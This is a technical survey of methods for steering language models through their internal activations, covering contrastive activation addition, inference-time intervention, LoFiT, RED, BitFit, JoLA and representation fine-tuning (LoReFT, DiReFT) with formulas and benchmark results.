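# Steering language models beyond activation addition: learned offsets, representation fine-tuning and spectral edits

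## Activation addition and its limits

Activation steering techniques change a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes while producing text. They leave the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged. Developers can also change behaviour by rewriting the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the weights further on new examples. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should be considered a third kind of adaptation, one that acts locally and that developers can switch off at any moment.

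The simplest form of steering adds one fixed vector to the model's internal state. It needs little compute and data, and for many behaviours it works on average. It also fails in ways consistent enough that researchers have built a series of replacements, each aimed at a particular shortcoming.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the early steering work used Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's seven-billion-parameter chat model, which has 32 layers and a d of 4,096. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

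Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. With H heads, each head computes a vector with d/H entries, which a matrix then maps back to the full width d. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small nonlinear network that processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

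An activation, written h, is the vector for one token at one layer. This vector is usually the residual stream, but it can also be the output of a single attention head or an MLP.

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector to h changes behaviour in a sensible way. In its weak form, it holds that some recognisable features, such as sentiment or refusal, correspond roughly to directions in activation space, and that the distance an activation reaches along such a direction tracks how strongly the feature is present. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews the evidence and accepts the weak form, but judges the strong form, in which practically all features behave this way, almost certainly false.

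### Adding a vector, step by step

The name "activation addition" comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, ActAdd, needs only two short prompts. In one example, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model continued some other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model produced a declaration of love. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

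A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA, which has become the standard version of activation addition.

The first step is to collect contrasting examples. CAA uses two-option questions with an answer letter already filled in. For a preference for quick rewards, a question might offer 100 dollars in a week (A) or 10 dollars now (B). One copy of the prompt ends in B, the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends in A. The copies are otherwise identical, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they have in common.

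Next, run the model on both copies, record the activation at the answer letter in some layer, and average the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(with behaviour) − h(without behaviour)]

This equals the mean activation on one set minus the mean on the other, hence the name difference in means. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used kind of steering vector. Computing it takes only forward passes and no training. Panickssery and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B Chat in under five minutes on one GPU.

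The next step is to choose the layer and the strength, written α. In their CAA experiments, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect on held-out questions, which was layer 13 in the 7B model and usually 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They also tried a wide range of strengths, then narrowed it because large values degraded the text.

Finally, during generation, the method adds αv to the activation at the chosen layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. On corrigibility, here a willingness to let people modify the model, the 13B model without steering gave an average probability of 0.57 to the answer showing the behaviour. Setting α = 1 raised that to 0.83, and α = −1 lowered it to 0.45. On sycophancy, adding the vector that should have increased the probability lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

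The third early method, inference-time intervention (ITI), changes the outputs of attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues used it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make LLaMA models answer truthfully more often. For each head, ITI first trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true answers from false ones using only that head's output. Many probes were no more accurate than chance, and the best reached 83.3%. ITI then adds ασθ to the outputs of only the K heads whose probes were most accurate. For each head, θ is a direction of length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the size of the shift in standard deviations.

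For the direction θ, Li and colleagues compared the probe's own direction with the line from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones. On a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, the line between the means raised LLaMA-7B from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe direction raised it to 34.8%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised the same score from 32.5% to 65.1%. They chose K = 48 and α = 15 by searching over settings, and they advise users to tune α by trial and error because too large a value makes the model answer "I have no comment" to more and more questions.

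### Steering as a function of the activation

All three methods replace an activation h with an edited one, f(h), and let the model carry on from there. In all three, f is the same kind of function:

f(h) = h + αv

ITI also amounts to a constant shift, because its shifts across the heads of a layer add up to one constant vector in the residual stream. In other steering methods, f may be an affine function, f(h) = Wh + b, where W is a matrix, or it may be nonlinear. Braun treats the choice of f, together with the objective that fixes its parameters, as the main difference between steering methods. A constant shift has few parameters and so needs few examples to estimate, but it may not be able to produce the change needed. A flexible f can represent almost any change, but it can also fit a few hundred training examples perfectly and still do something useless on new text.

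For example, suppose a direction u of length one corresponds to some behaviour. An activation from text without the behaviour has coordinate −2 along u, and one from text that already shows it has coordinate +3. Adding 4u moves them to 2 and 7. If text with the behaviour usually has a coordinate around 2 or 3, the first activation is now in the usual range, but the second is far above it. Adding less would reduce the overshoot but leave the first activation short. No constant suits both, because adding the same vector to each leaves them 5 apart.

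*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that CAA does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so α does not fully determine what the steered model does.

Making the size of the shift depend on the activation's current coordinate avoids the problem. One such rule replaces h with h + (3 − u·h)u, where u·h is the coordinate of h along u. The first activation moves by 5, the second does not move, and both end at 3.

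### Rank, SVD and LoRA

That last rule computes one number from the activation and changes the activation along one direction, so it has rank one. Rank counts the independent directions that an edit can depend on or change. A d × d matrix has rank at most r if it is a product BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. A maps the input to r numbers, and B uses them as weights in a sum of r fixed directions. The output therefore depends on the input only through those r numbers, however wide the activation is.

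*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a low-rank correction BA. A layer that computed W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, a full square matrix has about 151 million entries, while a rank-two correction has about 49,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even at that width. After training, a developer can add BA into W₀ and run the model at its original speed. Steering also leaves the original parameters frozen, though it changes activations rather than weights, and LoRA is a natural baseline for any steering method that involves training.

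Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions. The first pair is the input direction that the matrix stretches most and the output direction in which the result lands. The stretch factor is called a singular value. SVD then finds the next pair in the same way, with each new input and output direction at right angles to the earlier ones. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. If the values are 10, 3 and 0.1, dropping the third barely changes the matrix and reduces its rank from three to two.

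In steering, the matrix typically describes how two sets of activations vary together, such as those from neutral prompts and from prompts that show the behaviour. SVD then ranks directions by how much of this shared variation they account for, and the designer chooses how many to keep.

### Where a fixed vector goes wrong

The effect of steering varies a good deal between questions and datasets. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested CAA with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions, where each dataset covered a different behaviour. On average, steering raised the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour relative to its score for the other answer, but it lowered this relative score on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

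The vectors worked well where the differences between paired activations pointed in roughly the same direction, and poorly where they scattered. Averaging the differences produces a vector even when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour, and the problem can't be detected from the vector alone. Braun and colleagues tested one fairly old model in a multiple-choice format, and they were unsure whether their findings would apply to methods that use matrices.

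Similar problems appear in newer models and in free-form text. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours in each of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, only 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. These vectors also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours each, on average. A typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007.

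Many of these side effects occur together: steering makes the model wordier or terser, and many other behaviours change too. Others are harder to predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues could not predict side effects well from the angle between two steering vectors, because that angle is the same whichever vector is used for steering, while the side effects can differ.

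Steering methods other than difference in means are also unreliable. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of the models.

Later methods go after six weaknesses of the fixed vector:

- The vector comes from averages, and nothing in the recipe optimises it for the model's output. Averages also miss some differences altogether: Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, point to features that differ between two sets of activations in their spread and not in their mean. Learned offsets on attention heads (LoFiT) answer this weakness, as do steering vectors trained by gradient descent.

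- People set the place and the strength by hand, and habit may have picked the wrong places. Torop and colleagues found that the query and value vectors inside attention heads separated their test concepts well more often than the head outputs that ITI edits. LoFiT is again the main response.

- Every input gets the same push, with the overshoot that the example above shows. Affine edits and input-dependent steering both address it.

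- One direction may be too few. When Li and colleagues trained a second truthfulness probe at right angles to the first, it still beat chance, which suggests that truthfulness occupies a subspace of several dimensions. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) and spectral editing of activations (SEA) work with subspaces.

- Addition changes the norm, or length, of an activation, and later layers may never have met vectors of that length. This is the target of rotational edits and of other norm-preserving methods such as COAST, from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026).

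- Other abilities suffer as α grows. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that side effects generally rise together with the intended effect, and in *Steering at the Source* (2026) text lost coherence sooner under a push towards an extreme persona than under a push back towards neutral. Affine edits that look for the smallest sufficient change are one response, and input-dependent edits that hold back where no push is necessary are another.

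## Learned offsets on selected attention heads

ITI chooses heads by probe accuracy and computes its vectors from averages, but the heads with the highest probe accuracy may not be the ones that most affect the answer. LoFiT (localized fine-tuning on representations), introduced by Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), uses a few hundred examples to learn both which heads to edit and what to add to them, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

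### Choosing the heads, then training the vectors

Let z denote the output of one head at one token. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer, and each z has 128 entries.

The first stage gives every head in the model its own scaling vector A, with one entry for each entry of z, and changes the head's output to

z → (1 + A) ⊙ z

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An entry of 0.2 in A amplifies the matching entry of z by 20%, and an entry of −1 erases it. All the scaling vectors start close to zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before. Gradient descent then adjusts them together to make the model better at the training task. An L1 penalty, which charges for the total absolute size of the entries, pushes A back towards zero wherever scaling helps little. After training, LoFiT ranks the heads by the norm of A and keeps the top K.

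The second stage throws A away. Each of the K heads gets a trainable offset vector v, and training on the same examples fits these vectors:

z → z + v

The same v applies at every token and for every input. Training determines both the length and direction of v, so there is no strength α to set by hand.

LoFiT is still a form of activation addition, though people often group it with low-rank methods such as LoRA because both train few parameters. It learns which attention heads to edit and what vector to add to each. Like ITI, the finished edit adds the same vector whatever the activation is, so it can still push an activation too far.

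LoFiT also adds very few parameters. Yin and colleagues kept either 3% or roughly 10% of the attention heads. In Llama 2 7B, the larger setting is 96 heads with 128 parameters each, for a total of 12,288, or about 0.0002% of the model. The first stage temporarily trains another 131,072 parameters, which the finished model does not need. Accuracy rose with the number of heads edited, then levelled off at 10 to 20% of them.

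### Training compared with averaging

Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT on the base versions of Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, with three small datasets:

- TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The main score, MC1, is the share of questions on which the model gives the one correct answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. There were 326 training questions.
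- CLUTRR tells a short story about a family and asks how two of the characters are related (300 training questions).
- MQuAKE asks the model to imagine that some fact is different and then to answer a question that depends on the change (134 training questions).

For CLUTRR and MQuAKE, Yin and colleagues used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which raises the probability of the correct answer. For TruthfulQA, they used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a true answer relative to a false answer to the same question.

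LoFiT, using 3% of the heads, averaged 74.0 on Gemma-7B, 74.3 on Llama 2 7B and 74.6 on Llama 2 13B. The unsteered models averaged 39 to 41 and ITI averaged 46 to 49. Representation engineering, which extracts a vector from contrasting prompts and adds it to a whole layer, averaged 53 to 55.

The TruthfulQA part of this comparison is somewhat biased towards LoFiT, because MC1 compares the probabilities of true and false answers, which is almost exactly what preference training optimises, while ITI optimises nothing similar. But LoFiT's advantage carries over to written answers. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, and multiplied the two percentages. On Llama 2 7B, the product was 33.1 without steering, 42.6 with ITI and 58.9 with LoFiT. On the 13B model, ITI raised it only from 36.3 to 36.8, while LoFiT raised it to 61.2.

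### How much the choice of heads matters

LoFiT changes two things about ITI, so the totals can't show which change matters. Yin and colleagues separated them by training offsets on heads chosen in other ways, including at random. The table averages their results over the three models. It uses only MC1 for TruthfulQA, so its averages differ slightly from those above.

| Heads | Vectors | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
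|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| ITI's choice | Difference in means | 31.9 | 41.4 | 69.4 | 47.6 |
| Random | Trained | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| ITI's choice | Trained | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| LoFiT's choice | Trained | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Most of LoFiT's 35-point improvement over the unsteered models comes from training the vectors. Trained offsets on random heads account for about 31 points, and selecting the heads adds the other four. Training the vectors but choosing heads by ITI's method raises the average from 47.6 to 71.9.

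How much selecting heads helps also depends on the task. Selection adds about six points on TruthfulQA and five on MQuAKE, but only half a point on CLUTRR, which is too little to mean much with 450 test questions. On Llama 2 13B, random heads beat LoFiT's heads on CLUTRR, 90.7 to 89.7.

Still, the first stage does find something specific to the task. When Yin and colleagues trained TruthfulQA offsets on heads selected for a different task, accuracy fell by up to 10 points, and on Llama 2 13B it was sometimes lower than with random heads. Repeating the selection with a different random seed gave roughly the same heads, while the sets for two different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. Some offsets also look related to their task. Yin and colleagues passed the offsets through the matrix the model uses to score words, and several CLUTRR offsets gave high scores to "family", "descend"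 and "brother". These examples are hand-picked, and some TruthfulQA offsets gave high scores to meaningless fragments as well as to words such as "rarely" and "except".

LoFiT selects heads by scaling, even though it then edits them by addition. Yin and colleagues also tried training offsets on every head and keeping the heads with the largest ones, but this averaged only 69.9, barely better than choosing heads at random. They suspect that scaling overfits less because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already computes.

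Later work suggests that the choice of heads matters more when the vectors are untrained. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small autoencoder on each head to compress its activations into a short sequence of discrete codes, then ranks the heads by how well these codes separate true answers from false ones. On Llama 2 7B, using the selected heads with ITI's vectors raised MC1 from 32.9 to 39.3, though *REAL* also gave higher-ranked heads a larger shift in this case. With LoFiT's trained offsets, MC1 rose only from 58.1 to 59.6. Unlike averaging, training seems to make up for a mediocre choice of heads.

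Results on written answers complicate this. Zhan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat, and again multiplied the truthful and informative percentages. LoFiT scored 12.7 with its own heads and 21.4 with REAL's, while ITI scored 3.4 with its own heads and 21.4 with REAL's. With the better heads, then, trained offsets had no advantage over differences in means. The comparison covers only one model, and the judge was very strict, rating only 5% of the unsteered model's answers informative. In the LoFiT experiments, GPT-4 had rated 93% of the base version's answers informative, which is one reason not to rank TruthfulQA scores from different papers. Even so, the result suggests that multiple-choice scores alone are not enough to settle the question.

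Steering poorly chosen heads can also do harm. When Zhan and colleagues applied ITI to all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B Chat, MC1 fell to 17.8, from 28.5 without steering. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports a similar danger in making a model respect the order of priority among its instructions. Its usual procedure selects heads by how much each contributes directly to the score of the next token. Steering a random half of the heads instead worked substantially worse in every setting and raised the collapse rate about seventeenfold.

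A behaviour can depend on many heads. Da Silva and colleagues examined function vectors, which steer a model towards a task using the outputs of selected heads. Some tasks worked best with few heads, but translation out of English improved when the vector used 64 or 128. Instruction-tuned models also tended to need more heads than their base versions.

Even when applied only to selected heads, an averaged steering vector still contains every difference between the two sets of examples, not just the target behaviour. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) addresses this using a list of words related to the behaviour. It keeps the heads whose outputs can best be reconstructed from a few of those words' output directions, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions. On Mistral-7B, selecting heads without trimming the vector cut a toxicity score from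 0.237 to 0.003 but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 7.2 to 13.0. Trimming the vector as well gave a toxicity score of 0.020 and a perplexity of 8.2.

That is a good tradeoff, but the method does not always produce one. On a 7B DeepSeek model it cut sycophancy from 57.0 to 14.9 but nearly doubled perplexity, and on Llama 8B it slightly increased sycophancy.

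### Steering queries and values

DISCO, the method of Torop and colleagues, adds vectors earlier in an attention head's computation than the head's output. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

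Suppose we add a constant vector to each of these in turn, setting aside the way models encode word position:

- Adding αv to every value shifts the head's output by exactly αv, because the weights sum to one.
- Adding a constant to every key does nothing. It raises all the scores for a given query by the same amount, and the weights depend only on the differences between scores.
- Adding αq to the query changes where the head looks. For any two tokens i and j, with keys kᵢ and kⱼ, it multiplies the ratio of their weights by exp(α q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d′), where d′ is the number of entries in the key.

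Value steering therefore adds a constant to the head's output, as ITI and LoFiT do. DISCO differs from them in how it computes the vector, which comes from the values, and in which heads it selects. Query steering adds a constant vector to the query instead, and its effect depends on the prompt because it moves attention towards tokens whose keys point along q.

Torop and colleagues compared DISCO with seven other places to add a difference-in-means vector, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A version of DISCO came first in 13 of 16 experiments. Its largest lead was in Gemma 2 9B on corrigibility, which a language model scored from 1 to 4. The unsteered model scored 1.56, ITI 1.87 and CAA 2.45. Adding one vector to the shared input of the attention heads gave 3.03, and steering queries and values separately gave 3.61. Steering the shared input also shifts queries and values, but with the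 same strength for both. Queries tolerated three to eight times as much steering as values before the text degraded.

Whether it was better to steer queries or values depended on the question format. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, query steering scored 84.4% in multiple choice, against 79.0% for value steering. In written answers, 83.1% of responses were both true and informative with value steering, against 65.8% with query steering. Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering suits multiple choice because both answers are already in the prompt, so redirecting attention can help. They did not train any of these vectors and leave optimised ones to future work.

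### LoFiT as a form of fine-tuning

Once the vectors are trained, other cheap ways of training a model become the natural comparison. Yin and colleagues ran LoFiT against LoRA, against ReFT, which trains edits inside a small subspace of the activation, and against RED, which trains a scaling and an offset at every layer. LoFiT edited about 10% of the heads in these experiments. The results for Llama 2 7B, with 500 training examples or fewer per dataset, were:

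| Method | Trained numbers | Truthfulness and reasoning | Commonsense, reading and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | 12,288 | 74.1 | 60.7 |
| RED | 262,000 | 74.5 | 62.4 |
| ReFT | 2.10 million | 70.5 | 60.5 |
| LoRA | 4.19 million | 72.6 | 62.0 |

LoFiT performs roughly as well as RED, ReFT and LoRA while training about 21 times fewer parameters than RED, 170 times fewer than ReFT and 340 times fewer than LoRA. On the truthfulness and reasoning tasks, LoFiT had the best average on Llama 2 13B, and LoRA had the best on Gemma-7B, with 77.1 to LoFiT's 75.9. The ReFT figures call for some caution because Yin and colleagues found ReFT very sensitive to its settings and had to search over layers, rank, token positions, learning rate and batch size.

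On CLUTRR and MQuAKE, LoFiT beat both LoRA and RED with 100 training examples or fewer, and the three methods performed about equally with 300 to 1,000.

LoFiT also mostly preserved the model's other abilities. After training Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks it had not been trained for. With LoFiT, scores rose from 76.5 to 76.7 on TriviaQA, from 62.9 to 64.4 on Natural Questions and from 40.3 to 40.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. ITI lowered each score by two to four points. RED lowered the MMLU score by about five points, and LoRA lowered the TriviaQA score by three. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model and one training set, and none of the three benchmarks would detect damage to long-form writing.

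RED makes the same kind of bet on small edits without selecting any heads. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, take the output h of the MLP in every layer and replace it with

h → s ⊙ h + b

where s starts as all ones and b as all zeros. On Llama 2 7B this trains 0.26 million numbers. In a comparison judged by GPT-4, the resulting model beat the reference answers 81.7% of the time, against 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning, which is effectively a tie. The offset b does most of the work. On three language-understanding datasets, RED averaged 82.4, dropping the scaling lowered that to 81.1, and dropping the offset lowered it to 70.0. Yin and colleagues applied RED to the attention heads in their own comparison, because it worked better there than on the MLPs.

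*BitFit*, an older related method, trains offsets that the network already has instead of adding new ones. These offsets are bias terms, constant vectors that many layers add to their output. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only these, plus a small classifier for each task, in BERT, a model that classifies text and does not generate it. The biases make up less than 0.1% of BERT's parameters. On the validation data of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the larger BERT model averaged 84.2 with BitFit and 84.1 with full fine-tuning. On a question-answering dataset, BitFit did better when training data was scarce, and full fine-tuning did better as the data grew.

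Adding a trained offset is the same operation as adding a trained bias, so steering and fine-tuning differ little here. A developer could store LoFiT's offsets as biases and call the result a fine-tuned model.

In BitFit's experiments on the smaller BERT model, training as many randomly chosen parameters as there are biases scored 78.5, compared with 82.4 for training the biases and 62.1 for a frozen model. As with LoFiT's heads, the choice of what to train matters, but a random choice still brings most of the gain. The key biases did not change during training, as the algebra of key steering predicts.

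### Newer models and a successor

Yin and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on English tasks with short contexts and short answers, and they caution that results might differ with longer texts or larger models. Results on newer models are much weaker.

In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) reran LoFiT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with 200 training examples per task. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, LoFiT lowered Llama's accuracy from 40.0% to 27.8% but raised Qwen's from 37.2% to 43.1%, the only clear success. On commonsense reasoning, it raised Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 56.2%, compared with 66.6% for LoRA, and lowered Qwen's from 78.7% to 69.9%.

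The set-up may explain part of the gap with the original results. Lai and colleagues averaged each method over five hyperparameter settings, which penalises methods that need careful tuning, whereas Yin and colleagues searched for good learning rates and penalties for each model and task. These models are also instruction-trained and already follow the answer format well, so a small edit has less room to help and could damage more of what already works. But a developer who wants an edit that takes little compute probably doesn't want a long search for settings either, so the weaker figures are still informative.

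Lai and colleagues blame the two separate stages. LoFiT cannot change its choice of heads once it starts training the offsets, and the heads most worth rescaling need not be the ones most worth shifting. Their own method, JoLA, learns everything together:

z → (1 + gₘ m) ⊙ z + gₐ a

Here m is a scaling vector, a is an offset, and each head has two gates, gₘ and gₐ, with values between 0 and 1. All the gates start open. Training penalizes open gates, so a gate gradually closes unless its edit reduces the loss by more than the penalty. When both of a head's gates close, the head works exactly as in the original model. JoLA goes beyond addition because it can also scale activations, which makes the size of its edit depend on the activation. But Lai and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, found that offsets contributed more than scaling.

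In the same tests, JoLA scored 70.6% on commonsense reasoning and 47.0% on MMLU-Pro with Llama, and 82.4% and 51.6% with Qwen, higher than LoRA in all four cases. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on questions about social situations was 51.3% without training, 61.8% with LoRA and 72.2% with JoLA. Lai and colleagues did not include LoFiT in the 70B comparison.

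## Representation fine-tuning: learned edits inside a small subspace

JoLA can scale a head's output as well as shift it, but the change to each entry depends only on that entry's value. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains edits that depend on the whole activation and change it along a few learned directions, again with the model's weights frozen. In *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) derived the main version, LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), from a technique interpretability researchers use to find out what a network's activations represent.

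### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention tests a guess about where a network stores a piece of information. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input, copies part of the source activation into the base run, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how such a test can mislead. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂, and answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. One might guess that h₁ stores the first input.

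The base input (0, 1) gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ stored the first input, copying 0.60 into the base run would make the network behave as if both inputs were 1. But the two activation values then sum to only 1.54, and the output is still "false".

The network represents the two inputs along separate directions, which are tilted from the coordinate axes. The first input lies along (0.94, 0.34). The base activation has coordinate 0 along this direction, and the source has coordinate 1. Copying only that coordinate from the source into the base gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum of the two values rises to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

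This second kind of swap is a distributed interchange intervention. For a base activation h and a source activation s, it is

h → h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The r rows of the matrix R are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Rh and Rs give the coordinates of h and s along those rows. Rᵀ converts the difference, Rs − Rh, back into a full-width vector. Adding that vector to h gives a result with the source's coordinates inside the subspace spanned by the rows and the base's coordinates everywhere else.

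Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds R by gradient descent. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, works out what the algorithm would output after each swap, and trains R to make those outputs likely. Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that takes four objects as input and classifies whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. DAS found one subspace for whether the first pair is equal and another for whether the second pair is, and every swap had the predicted effect.

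Every swap also worked in a second network, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. But the subspace that seemed to store a relation between two words turned out to store the identities of the two words together. So even when every swap works, some doubt remains about what a subspace contains.

With DAS, the researcher must also find the right number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a trained mask that determines how many dimensions to swap.

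### Replacing the source with a learned target

Steering has no source input. A developer knows what the model should output, but has no second prompt whose activation holds the right coordinates. LoReFT therefore learns to compute those coordinates from the activation itself, replacing Rs with Wh + b:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R still selects the subspace. W is a matrix with r rows and d columns, and b is a list of r numbers. Together they determine a target for each coordinate in the subspace. Training fits R, W and b.

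Subtracting Rh makes the edit set coordinates instead of adding to them. Multiplying the edited activation by R gives its new coordinates in the subspace. Since the rows of R are orthonormal, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and the new coordinates are

Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

The old coordinates cancel, and the other d − r directions do not change at all.

For example, suppose activations have three entries, with R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 0.5, 0) and b = 3. The edit sets the first entry to 3 plus half the second entry and leaves the other two unchanged. The table compares this edit with adding 1.5 to the first entry.

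| Activation | After adding 1.5 | After LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (3.5, 1, 0) | (3.5, 1, 0) |
| (5, 1, 0) | (6.5, 1, 0) | (3.5, 1, 0) |
| (2, 3, 0) | (3.5, 3, 0) | (4.5, 3, 0) |

Activation addition keeps the first two activations 3 apart, while LoReFT raises one by 1.5 and lowers the other by 1.5. LoReFT sets a higher target for the third activation because its second entry is larger.

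The rule h + (3 − u·h)u, which avoided overshoot in the earlier example, is the simplest case of LoReFT, with R = u, W = 0 and b = 3. Plain addition is another special case. If W equals R, Wh and Rh cancel, leaving h + Rᵀb, a constant shift. Training could in principle produce either.

Wu, Arora and colleagues trained reduced versions on arithmetic word problems to test how much each part contributes. The figures are average accuracy over four datasets.

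| Edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant: h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Set to a constant: h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Full LoReFT: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Setting coordinates to a constant beat adding a constant by about six points on the smaller model and eight on the larger, with the same number of parameters. Letting the target depend on the activation added another five and a half points on the smaller model but only two on the larger. This is good evidence that adding a constant limits performance even when gradient descent chooses the vector. However, the results come from a single type of task, and the two constant versions trained half as many parameters as full LoReFT and used settings tuned for LoReFT.

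### DiReFT

Wu, Arora and colleagues also propose a simpler edit, DiReFT:

h → h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are r × d matrices whose values are unconstrained during training. DiReFT drops both the orthonormality requirement and the subtraction, which shortens training. Wu, Arora and colleagues describe it as LoRA applied directly to activations at certain positions.

The DiReFT formula is harder to interpret than LoReFT's. In LoReFT, Wh + b gives the activation's coordinates in the subspace after the edit. In DiReFT, W₁h + b gives only the amounts to add along the rows of W₂, which need not be orthogonal or have unit length.

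Yet the two formulas can produce the same edits. LoReFT's bracket equals (W − R)h + b, and because W can be any matrix, so can W − R. W could therefore learn the effect of the subtraction by itself. Similarly, W₂ can be replaced by a matrix with orthonormal rows if W₁ and b are adjusted to compensate. The orthonormality constraint and the subtraction affect only how training proceeds and which solution it finds.

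The experiments fit this. Dropping only the subtraction from LoReFT gave scores of 42.9 on LLaMA-7B and 49.3 on LLaMA-13B, almost the same as the full version. DiReFT scored somewhat lower, at 40.6 and 48.0. The subtraction matters much more when the target is constant, because there is then no W to absorb it.

### Function, positions and layer

Wu, Arora and colleagues define an intervention as a layer l, a set P of token positions, and a function Φ that maps one activation to another. After the model computes layer l, the intervention replaces each activation h at the positions in P with Φ(h) and leaves the others unchanged. Later layers use the result. A ReFT method is a set of such interventions, each with its own parameters, in which no two edit the same position at the same layer.

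This definition also covers the earlier methods:

| Method | Function | Positions | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (CAA) | h + αv, with v computed from averages | All after the user's prompt | One layer |
| LoFiT | z + v, with v trained | All | Outputs of selected heads |
| RED | s ⊙ h + b, with s and b trained | All | Every layer |
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | First and last few tokens of the prompt | Chosen layers |

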